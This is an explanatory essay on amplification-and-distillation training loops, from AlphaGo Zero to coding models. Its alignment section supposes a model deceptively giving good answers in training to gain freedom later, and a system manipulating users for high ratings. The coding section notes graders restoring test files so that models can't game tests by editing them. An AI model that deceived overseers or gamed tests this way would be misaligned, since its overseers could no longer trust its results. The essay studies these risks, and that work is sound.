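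KataGo also learned more from each finished game. Besides predicting the winner, its network predicted the final margin and which player would own each point on the board. If a player loses because of a misjudged fight in one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. But the ownership prediction will be badly wrong in that corner and roughly right elsewhere, so training mostly corrects the network's evaluation of that corner. Training also took less compute because it started with a small network and moved to larger ones as it went on. Wu also supplied some Go-specific inputs by hand.

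Later versions of KataGo used up much of this saving to become stronger. By 2022, its training had taken the equivalent of over 15,000 V100 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the first main run.

Jang's 2026 rebuild was cheaper still. Jang received about $10,000 in computing credit and spent roughly $4,000 of it on exploration and $3,000 on the final training run. The program trained against existing KataGo networks, so these figures don't show the cost of learning Go from nothing. At the time of the interview, Jang was still checking whether it could learn from random play. Jang expects the first team to achieve something to spend much more than later teams, which can learn from an existing strong program.

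Jang did find some ways to make training from scratch faster or simpler. GPUs are faster now, and a simple program that alternates between playing and training can replace DeepMind's more complicated set-up. Learning on a 9 × 9 board first also gives the value function a useful start on the full board. AlphaGo Zero spent much of its first day catching up with the network trained on human games, and Jang thinks starting on a small board could cut much of this time.

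In *AutoGo*, the project's code repository, Jang at one point reported that the program had a 77% win rate against a recent KataGo network. This is weak evidence that the program is the better Go player, because it was trained specifically to beat KataGo. Other researchers have beaten KataGo more convincingly with programs that play Go badly.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to defeat KataGo. These adversaries learned through an AlphaZero-style loop, but played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of themselves. They trained only on their own moves, so that they would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

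The first adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It worked by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo surrounded most of the board but left a few of the adversary's stones inside its territory. When both players passed, the Tromp-Taylor rules gave KataGo no points for empty areas that also touched those stones, and the adversary won with one small corner. Two people settling the score by agreement would probably have treated the stones as captured. But KataGo had trained and was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so passing was a mistake.

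The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory that it could not lose. This blocked the trick and barely weakened KataGo. They trained a second adversary against the defended version, and it exploited a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react in time and loses the whole group.

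The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the defended KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a level at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the original KataGo with ten million simulations per move, the adversary won 72%. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

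Amateur players can beat these adversaries, so the adversaries have not found a generally better way to play. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The problem isn't limited to KataGo, since Wang and colleagues found that the attack worked on other Go programs without further training. Timbers and colleagues separately trained an adversary that won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations.

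KataGo's developers added the attacks to its training data, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring attack, running several rounds of attack and defence, and replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which may make it stronger, but the 2024 results suggest it won't fix this weakness.

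### Why self-play leaves these holes

In self-play, a program learns about the positions it reaches against itself. If neither side knows how to attack a ring-shaped group, such groups survive in the training games, and the value function learns to treat them as safe. The program finds the weaknesses that its own style of play exposes, but it remains vulnerable to strategies that a player of that style is unlikely to try.

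Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proofs require each player to find the best possible reply to the opponent's past play. AlphaGo Zero's loop only searches for moves somewhat better than those the current network would choose, against a recent version of the same network. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so training can't come close to checking every reply.

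Comparing a program only with its predecessors can also give a false picture of progress, because wins can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Go, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players of games like Go.

Searching longer provides only limited help because the search relies on the same value function. The search may keep rating the ring as safe until its simulations reach the capture, and by then it may be too late to save the stones.

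The ring attack is strong evidence that a human strategy can beat AlphaGo's style of play, at least for publicly available programs of the same type, although Jang said on the podcast that no human strategy seems able to. The loop reliably produced programs that beat people who play normally, which is a weaker achievement than playing well against everyone.

### Which features of Go were necessary?

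In Go, the loop had an exact score, a perfect simulator that took little compute to run, a short list of legal moves, an opponent of matching strength, and a search that reliably improved play. Later programs worked without some of these. The evidence suggests that the loop needs a trustworthy result, many attempts that each take little compute, and a way to improve on the current policy. The short list of moves and the matching opponent made learning easier, but other methods can replace them.

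**Go games have an exact score.** Every successful program described above learned from the true result of each game, even MuZero, which had to learn how the game worked. None of these projects tested training without this information, so the evidence that it was necessary is indirect. The scoring doesn't have to match human practice exactly. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and still won matches under the slightly different Chinese rules. The public version of AutoGo also uses Chinese rules and removes dead stones before scoring. The early-passing trick shows the risk in such differences, since the training rules can reward something that human players would not count as a win.

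The score in Go is also unusually informative because it is the sum of the outcomes at 361 points, so KataGo could learn from the ownership of each one. If a game produced only a winner, the result would still be exact but would be less help in locating mistakes.

The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run. AlphaGo Zero used them both to simulate future moves during search and to run its training games. MuZero replaced the rules in the search with a learned model, but it still played its training games in the real environment, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and the final result. So the loop can work without a perfect model for planning, but nobody has shown that it can reach this level in Go without a huge number of real games.

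The speed of simulating Go also mattered. A computer can work out the result of a Go move in a tiny fraction of a second, without waiting for anything outside the computer. By the estimate above, the three-day run involved about 1.2 trillion simulations. If each had taken one second, the run would have needed about 37,000 years of computing time.

Go has few enough legal moves that AlphaGo Zero's network could rate all of them in a single pass, and its search could return to the same move hundreds of times. The number is still large for a board game, typically about 250 compared with about 35 in chess, which is one reason older search methods struggled with Go. The Gumbel search needs only a small sample of moves, but the sample has to include good moves often enough, which becomes harder as the number of options grows.

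A program that plays itself always has an opponent of matching strength, so it wins about half its games at every stage of training. This is the most informative win rate. If a player wins with probability p, the average information in one result is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Patel similarly argued in the interview with Jang that a learner that almost always fails gets very little information from each attempt.

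A program can learn without playing itself if someone supplies a series of opponents of suitable difficulty. Wang and colleagues did this when they trained an adversary to attack KataGo. With random initial weights, the adversary would have lost nearly every game to the full-strength KataGo, so they started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. MuZero's results on Atari show that a program can also learn without any opponent, since many of those games have none. The games award points along the way, so even a weak player's score can rise as it improves.

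Self-play creates this series of opponents automatically, but it also helps cause the holes described above, because an opponent with the same strengths as the player tends to have the same blind spots.

The loop needs a search that reliably improves play, because without a better player to imitate it has nothing to distil. Self-play can work without such a player in some games, such as backgammon, where the program TD-Gammon reached master level in the 1990s by training a value function on games against itself. Early Go programs that learned in similar ways reached only a weak amateur level, although they also had much simpler models than AlphaGo Zero.

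Anthony and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Hex. Their loop learned to play significantly better than a version of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that learns only from who won. This supports using search as the teacher, but the teacher doesn't need a search tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) temporarily adjusted a neural network for each position and used the improved choices for expert iteration in Hex, producing a player that defeated MoHex 2.0, a strong Hex program.

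Jang also describes a substitute for games like StarCraft, where searching ahead is difficult. Researchers hold one opponent fixed and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that beats it. They repeat this for several opponents, then train a single policy to imitate the moves of all these specialists. This keeps the basic structure of the loop, but each specialist requires its own long training run, whereas in Go, search produced an improved target for a position in 0.4 seconds.

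## Can the loop work without an external measure of success?

AlphaGo Zero and its successors all learned from the actual results of games. In Christiano's version of the loop, a model X learns from the answers that a human H reaches with the help of several copies of X, with no outside score to check those answers. Early copies of X give useless help, so the loop might never get started, or it might reinforce X's mistakes. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles, using the known right answers only to measure progress.

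### Learning from subquestions

In one puzzle, X has to apply a shuffling rule σ many times. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3 and 3 to 8, and the question is where 1 ends up after five steps, written σ⁵(1). H can look up a single step but relies on X for anything longer. H asks X for σ²(1), and X answers 2. H then asks for σ²(2), and X answers 3. Finally, H looks up σ(3) and answers 8.

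The general rule is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra lookup when the number of steps is odd. Applying this rule recursively until only lookups remain would take 63 lookups for σ⁶³, the same number as applying σ one step at a time. But if X can already compute σ³¹, H only needs to ask X two questions and do one lookup.

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. H answers sample questions with X's help. For each question Q, the system records the subquestions H asks, X's answers to them, and H's final answer A.
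2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestion H will ask next and what H will finally answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to predict the final answers from the questions alone.

H′ is there to save H's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole puzzle. It has to keep learning because X's answers change as X improves.

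X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only the questions it can handle without help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too.

| Puzzle | Question | How H divides it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
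| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings matching a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first `*` with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Find the first step and ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

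X learned all five puzzles and needed only modestly more training steps than a model trained on the true answers. The second model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas H handled at most 24,000 queries for any puzzle. X also trained on a very large number of answers, but H′ produced them, which saved the expert's time.

The loop took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. Producing an answer takes three to ten calls to X and H′, and X trains on each answer about ten times, so amplification and distillation use roughly the same amount of computation. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, used nearly all its computation for amplification.

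Some of the engineering was meant to keep the loop stable. The researchers started with puzzles of size 8 and raised the size, up to 64, whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The model trained on true answers needed the same gradual start. When H′ consulted X, it used an average of X's weights over about 1,000 recent batches, so that X's answers didn't change too abruptly.

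The loop had external facts, though no external score. When H looked up a single step of σ or a single link in the network, the answer was always correct, and so was H's way of combining answers. Together these determine the right answer to every question, so X's errors on the simplest questions get corrected, and the corrections spread to harder ones. In Go, the results of finished games provide the same kind of correction.

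The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loop can be stable when the decomposition is sound, but it didn't test whether people can supply a sound decomposition, because H was a short hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody yet knew whether a model could learn the messier decompositions that real tasks require. OpenAI said at the time that using a real person would introduce complications, and that it planned to do so later. The researchers also chose the training questions to include every subquestion H might ask. For a real task, a designer would have to work out what those subquestions are.

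### The case for alignment

The safety argument for Christiano's loop is that it has no proxy reward for a system to exploit. Suppose a company instead trains a system to maximise how satisfied users say they are. Reported satisfaction is a reasonable stand-in for long-term benefit until a capable system starts optimising it. The system may then learn to hide problems or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

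H's values affect the result through how H combines X's answers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Nobody can judge a whole design at a glance, and waiting to see how one works in practice would take about ten years per data point. H can instead ask copies of X how many people each design would serve, what it would cost and what could go wrong. H still has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth and which risks are acceptable, and X learns those judgements along with the facts.

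Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, argues by induction, using a personal assistant as the example. The first model learns to act as a human, H, would. H then assigns one copy to schedule meetings, another to order lunch and a third to handle the budget. Each copy acts as H would, so there is reason to hope that the whole team serves H's interests. If the next model learns to reproduce the team's decisions without picking up new aims, it serves those interests too, and the same argument applies to the next round.

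A system that is aligned in this sense can still make mistakes. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives the example of a robot asked to paint a wall by a user who hopes for blue. If the robot tries to use the colour the user wants, it is aligned even if it guesses wrong and paints the wall green. In a comment in the same explainer, Christiano says the scheme is meant to prevent only catastrophes that the system brings about on purpose, not catastrophic mistakes.

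### Does alignment survive each step?

Cotra presents both halves of the inductive step as hopes, and critics have attacked each of them.

Well-meaning people can together produce something that none of them would endorse. For example, if thousands of people each spend one day on a fragment of an engineering design and nobody understands the finished machine, it could be dangerous despite their good intentions. Selection can also cause trouble, because when many copies send answers up a chain, the persuasive ones are more likely to reach the top, whether or not they are true.

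Christiano replies that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever will win approval, and not simply from combining parts. The aim is to find ways of combining weak models that add capability without adding that kind of search. Christiano agrees that a team of aligned agents could unintentionally carry out a harmful optimisation, and regards this as an experimental question about how far people can divide up thinking. This seems right, but the induction still depended on a method of combination that nobody had yet specified.

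*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* questions whether an agent will stay aligned as it gains new abilities. The agent may be aligned on everything it could do before, but each round of the loop enables it to do things that nobody has checked. For example, a good record of scheduling meetings is weak evidence of how it will handle a company's finances.

Rare errors are a further problem, because a bigger team has more chances to make them. If an answer depends on 1,000 subtasks and each has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, at least one will go wrong about 63% of the time. Christiano proposes giving each subtask to several copies of the model and taking the majority answer, a method called reliability amplification. With three copies that fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a million per subtask, and the chance of any failure in 1,000 subtasks drops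 to about 0.3%. This takes three times as much work.

Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs rather than independently, and voting doesn't help with those inputs. For these cases, Christiano proposes security amplification, which breaks information into pieces too small to mislead any copy. A copy that never reads a whole web page can't be manipulated by it, but it also can't detect that the page as a whole is suspicious.

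Christiano took these worries seriously and ran a contest for objections to the scheme, the *Prize for probable problems*. Its awards included $5,000 to Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety debates, for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. A corrigible system is one that leaves people able to correct it. Another $3,000 went to an argument that security amplification is likely to be harder than it looks.

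Distillation may be the weaker half of the step. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assesses iterated amplification and its rivals partly on outer and inner alignment. A proposal is outer-aligned if it trains for the right goal, and inner-aligned if the resulting model pursues that goal. The transport example concerns only outer alignment. X learns to reproduce the team's answers, but as Christiano and colleagues note, it may reach them in a completely different way from H. That flexibility makes X efficient, but it also means that people can't infer X's reasons from the team's reasoning. A model could give good answers in training because its goal is to help, or because good answers earn it more freedom later.

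One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called safe distillation the hardest challenge of the approach. A reply listed three relevant lines of research: searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, proving things about its behaviour, and studying how it works internally. Christiano also expects the loop itself to help, because the supervisor in each round is the amplified team, which should be more capable than the model in training. The gap between the most capable trusted system and the one it supervises should therefore stay small. Critics answer that the loop still needs a safe first model, and that a learning method powerful enough to imitate a person well may already be powerful enough to produce a model with its own aims.

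Even a safe method of distillation might be too slow to matter if other developers don't use it. The same commenter gave a 5% chance that an aligned agent built this way would take at most twice as long to develop as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Christiano had written in 2017 that the basic strategy had perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually producing harmless agents as good as the best of their kind. These are guesses about slightly different questions, but they give some idea of how much informed people disagreed.

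### Dividing up a programming problem

All of this assumes that people can break hard problems into easy ones. Ought, a non-profit set up to study how machine learning could help people think, investigated that assumption under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the person has 10,100 helpers. Yet none of them has more than 15 minutes to learn anything, so it is unclear whether even a much larger group could answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics.

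Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for optimism. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model have no rivalries and no careers to protect. The copies can also work one after another on a task that can't be done in parallel. Most importantly, a team of copies doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, training can produce a single model that matches the team, and the next round can build on that model.

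The closest direct test on code ran between September and November 2018 and is described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). In it, 103 volunteer programmers attempted problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program to solve. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the problem to someone who had never seen it. The players shared a code editor and a document for notes. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had suggested the game.

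The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem for almost seven hours in total and failed, although the organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this sort. A one-line bug that wrongly ruled out a digit remained in the code through to the last player. On another problem, the final answer was off by about one part in a hundred million.

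Reading the notes took up much of the time. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and using the full ten minutes to catch up. The work went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. On a problem about prime numbers, one player had worked out that the program needed a fast test for primes, and the next could write it without understanding the rest. Players began to mark which notes others could skip, and some spent their whole turn tidying up.

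Writing a function that tests whether a number is prime is easy to delegate, because a person can specify it in a sentence. Finding a bug is often harder to delegate, because the person looking has to know both what the program should do and what it does, and the cause may lie anywhere in the code. This is a difficulty for any attempt to program by decomposition.

The four successes in 40 are hard to interpret. The players spent a total of 48 hours, or about 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed. Many chains ended early, and only 25 had more than five players. There was also no comparison group of people working alone on the same problems.

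The relay was probably a worse way to get programs written than having one programmer work for an hour. For the training loop, though, the relay should be compared with one programmer working for ten minutes. Someone with ten minutes would rarely finish a problem that takes at least 20, so the four solved problems are modest evidence that handing work on can add something. They don't show whether it adds enough to justify the extra effort.

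The relay also differed from Christiano's scheme, which it was meant to inform. Players saw the whole problem and worked one after another, whereas his scheme uses a branching tree in which each helper sees only a subquestion. Ought (2018) described Relay as an exploratory project to find out which strategies people come up with when nobody imposes that structure. Goldhaber later wrote that the project hadn't been very informative about the larger question, since the poor results could have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

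Ought then had people evaluate arguments piece by piece instead of producing answers that way. In experiments on claims about film reviews, participants who each saw one step could catch some false arguments, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in arguments of five steps or fewer. Ought ended this work in late 2019 and later built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool.

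### Can a language model improve by reasoning alone?

Language models have since made it possible to try decomposition with helpers that don't tire and know far more than any volunteer. Wei Dai has more recently asked why AI companies don't just amplify these models by having them reason for longer, train them on the results, and repeat. Although the models have learned from almost everything people have written, companies mainly improve them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each attempt. Dai wondered whether the problem is with language models, with human reasoning, or with reasoning itself, in which case nothing can become arbitrarily capable just by thinking.

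One commenter pointed to a lack of evidence as an obstacle. Thought alone can't produce a reliable forecast of the weather a year from now, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until they make the prediction useless. Even when thinking would work, testing is often faster. A programmer could spend an hour deducing how a server will respond to an unusual request, or could send the request and see.

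The same commenter also questioned Dai's premise, arguing that much of RLVR is the familiar loop in which a model takes a long time to find a solution and is then trained to find such solutions faster. On this view, companies still use amplification but have added a check on which results are worth distilling. Another commenter agreed, but added that the model needs a good sense of where to look, because random search in a huge space would never find a solution. The internet holds enough worked mathematics and code to give it that sense, though perhaps only up to somewhat beyond the human range.

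Part of the difficulty comes from conflating two kinds of outside help. A thermometer gives a forecaster information that no reasoning could supply. A proof checker catches a mathematician's mistakes but adds no new information, because the answer already follows from the axioms. A model that reasoned perfectly would still need the thermometer, but not the proof checker.

Existing models need something to catch their mistakes. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with itself, its performance improved at first and then collapsed. This suggests that a model's agreement with itself becomes an unreliable measure of correctness after heavy training to increase it. The collapse doesn't prove that there is a limit to what a model can learn by reasoning, because the correct answers could be deduced. The 2018 loop avoided this problem because its lookups and its rules for combining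 answers were always correct.

Some questions in programming can be answered by reasoning alone, while others need outside evidence. In principle, a model could work out whether a function sorts a list correctly from its code and the definition of sorting. But the code doesn't determine whether customers will find a new checkout page confusing, so somebody has to ask them or watch them use it.

Alignment researchers, whose field produced Christiano's scheme, also have reasons to prefer problems with an external measure of success. In 2026 Anthropic built automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them failures to fix one at a time, each with an existing objective benchmark. It contrasted these with problems such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, where a person has to judge the work and may miss errors.

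## How is the loop run on code?

To run the loop on code, engineers replace the Go board with a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. A language model replaces the Go network, and its moves are the tokens that make up its reasoning, commands and edits. The other parts of the loop also have counterparts:

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
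| Policy | Probabilities for 362 moves | Probabilities for the next token |
| Amplification | 1,600 simulations of tree search | Longer reasoning, many attempts, running the program, several agents |
| Verifier | The rules of Go | A test suite |
| Distillation | Training on the search's move probabilities | Fine-tuning on successful attempts, or a policy-gradient update |

Tree search has carried over poorly to text and code, so most projects amplify their models in simpler ways. A model can reason at length before it answers, or run its program, read the error messages and try again. It can also make many attempts and keep the best one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares this to giving ten employees the same project and having an eleventh choose the best report. Agents can also work one after another. *AgentDiscover* (2026), for example, periodically clears its agent's working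 memory and has the fresh agent read the records of past attempts. It reports that these resets save money and help the agent find new ideas.

A test suite is a set of small programs that run parts of the software and check the results. Checking a program with a test suite is less reliable than scoring a game by the rules of Go, because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

### One round on one bug

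Suppose a software library has a function that converts text such as "1h30m" into minutes. A user reports that "1h30m" gives 60 instead of 90. The engineers give the model this report, called an issue, and a copy of the repository in an isolated environment where it can run commands safely.

The model searches for the function, runs it to reproduce the error, and finds that the code stops reading after the first unit. It edits the code, reruns the existing tests, fixes anything it has broken, and submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines.

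The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) also restore the original test files before grading, so the model gains nothing by editing them.

Suppose the model makes eight separate attempts and two succeed. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0. The simplest way to distil this result is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers keep the two successful attempts and train the model to make each token in those attempts more likely, given everything that came before it.

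Another common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also learns from the failures. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, give its central formula, the advantage of attempt i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group of attempts at the same task. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed attempt less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts.

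If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this bug.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whereas AlphaGo Zero had a separate target for every move. If a successful attempt includes unnecessary steps, GRPO's update reinforces those steps too.

A newer method, self-distillation, does something similar for code. After an attempt, a second copy of the model receives the original problem, the test results and, if one exists, a correct solution from another attempt. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes how this copy assigns new probabilities to the tokens in the first attempt. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so it can learn which part of the attempt went wrong. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes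 another version, in which the model uses the error messages to write a corrected answer, then learns to produce that answer directly. Both versions fit the definition of IDA closely, since the teacher is the same model with extra help.

The results so far are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested the method on 131 contest problems and found that it worked better with larger models, which seem to be better at judging their own mistakes. But *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from the feedback on tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics chips. The model scored 26.3% when its teacher received the feedback and 30.4% when it didn't, possibly because these tasks already gave detailed scores for speed, so the error messages added little.

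### Early self-training

The first versions of the loop for language models used only successful attempts. In STaR (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. They then repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so the training data also included some questions it couldn't yet answer.

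ReST-EM, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, applied a similar method to mathematics and programming. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, an automatic check removed the wrong ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rest. On the programming problems, most of the improvement came in the first round and further rounds made the results worse, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept improving over hundreds of rounds.

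Reinforcement learning from test results has since become standard. Wei and colleagues list more than half a dozen openly released models from 2025 that were trained extensively on software tasks, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Another, DeepSWE, was trained with reinforcement learning alone, using rewards that came from running the code. Developers adopted this method partly because the best models have no stronger model to imitate, and expert-written solutions are slow and expensive to produce.

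### Ord's proposal

In his 2025 essay, Ord proposed applying the loop to language models more literally. Developers would start with a model such as GPT-4o, called M₀, and amplify it by letting it reason at great length before answering. They would then train the next model, M₁, to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning, and repeat the process with M₁. If this worked as it did in Go, the final model could be very capable even without long reasoning.

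Ord had several doubts. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or each new model might need to be much larger than the last to absorb what the amplified model had worked out. The process might need too many rounds, or each round might take too long, and the engineering problems could take years to solve. Ord also thought the process might work only in mathematics and coding, because those fields offer reliable ways to check an answer.

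In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave the literal version perhaps a 10% chance of working, but thought something like it had a substantial chance. Ord also questioned how useful the resulting skill would be. A person who wins programming contests is usually good at other intellectual work, but a model trained on precisely specified problems may not be.

Ord's essay also suggests a less ambitious plan. Developers could have a reasoning model write many programs, keep those that are correct and efficient, and add them to the next base model's training data. This would require only one round of amplification for each new base model.

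### Is RLVR an instance of the loop?

RLVR, the method in the bug example, can reasonably be considered a form of IDA. Suppose a model fixes a bug on 25% of its attempts. If engineers let it make many attempts and keep only those that pass the tests, the model and tests together fix the bug almost every time. This sampling and filtering is the amplification step, and training the model on the successful attempts is the distillation step.

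The mathematics supports this view. Let p be the model's chance of success on a problem, π(y) the probability that it makes attempt y, and r(y) the reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected reward is then p, and basic reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in the direction that raises p fastest:

∇p = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = p × (the average of ∇log π(y) over successful attempts)

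The average on the right is the direction in which fine-tuning on the successful attempts would move the model. On a single problem, a small reinforcement learning step and a small fine-tuning step therefore point the same way. They weight problems differently, because basic reinforcement learning multiplies the step by p and so learns less from hard problems. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation.

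Even so, RLVR differs from AlphaGo Zero's loop. AlphaGo Zero's search combines the results of 1,600 simulations into a judgement that no single simulation contains. In RLVR, the model produces each successful attempt on its own, and the tests only select which attempts to reinforce. If one attempt identifies the cause of a bug and another contains a good idea for fixing it, ordinary RLVR can't combine them.

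The amplified system in RLVR also depends on the tests. AlphaGo Zero could use its search in a match because it had the rules of Go. A coding model that receives a new issue usually has no tests for the correct fix, so it can't select its successful attempts by running tests.

RLVR also doesn't usually teach a model to answer without thinking, which is what Ord proposed. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the model's answers grew longer during training. RLVR teaches a model to succeed in fewer attempts, but each attempt may involve more reasoning.

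RLVR is therefore best seen as expert iteration with a very simple expert, the model plus a filter. This expert is much better than the model on problems the model sometimes solves, but no better on those it never solves. This was less of a problem for AlphaGo Zero, because its search improved its play in most positions and every game had a winner to learn from.

### Where do suitable problems come from?

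To learn from its own attempts, a coding model needs problems that it solves some of the time. A problem becomes useless for training once the model always solves it. In Go, self-play provided an opponent of matching strength, but software has no natural equivalent.

Researchers have collected many problems from real projects. SWE-Gym contains about 2,400 tasks from 11 Python projects, and SWE-rebench has more than 21,000 tasks. Automatic methods can produce many more bugs, but most don't account for what the model can already do. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes high-quality tasks as scarce despite these collections, and tries to produce better ones by studying the agent's own attempts.

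Jiang and colleagues create new tasks by asking the model to improve its earlier solutions. They favour starting points from which the model's attempts vary most in quality. If attempts are scored pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when the model passes half the time, as a player does against an equal opponent. Training on related tasks can also help a model get started. In their tests, a model could not learn a machine-learning task about requests for free pizza when trained on it alone, but it did learn when they added two related tasks.

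### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues went further and had a model create all its own problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. This gives three kinds of problem:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that produces a given output
- write a program that matches several examples of inputs and outputs

The same model then tries to solve the problems, and the computer checks its answers. For proposing a problem, the model receives a reward of 1 minus its average success rate at solving it, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

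They trained several sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model. The table shows average scores before and after training:

| Model size (parameters) | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The 7-billion model's coding average was 0.3 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that larger models gained more overall, but that difference came from mathematics. The coding gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, which shows no clear advantage for larger models. On problems like those it was trained on, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones were still improving.

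"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Wei and colleagues also point out that a model can master Python by running short programs, but it can't discover how real software projects are organised that way.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, question whether such methods are self-play. In Go, one player wins and the other loses, but a model that proposes and solves problems is generating its own curriculum. Using the same three kinds of coding problem, they found that the amount a model could learn from the data it generated varied substantially from round to round. They argue that sustained progress also requires new information from outside and a model whose capacity grows.

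### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei and colleagues applied self-play to real repositories. One model both plants bugs and repairs them. To plant a bug, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, and then removes some code or undoes an earlier improvement so that some tests fail. It also removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.

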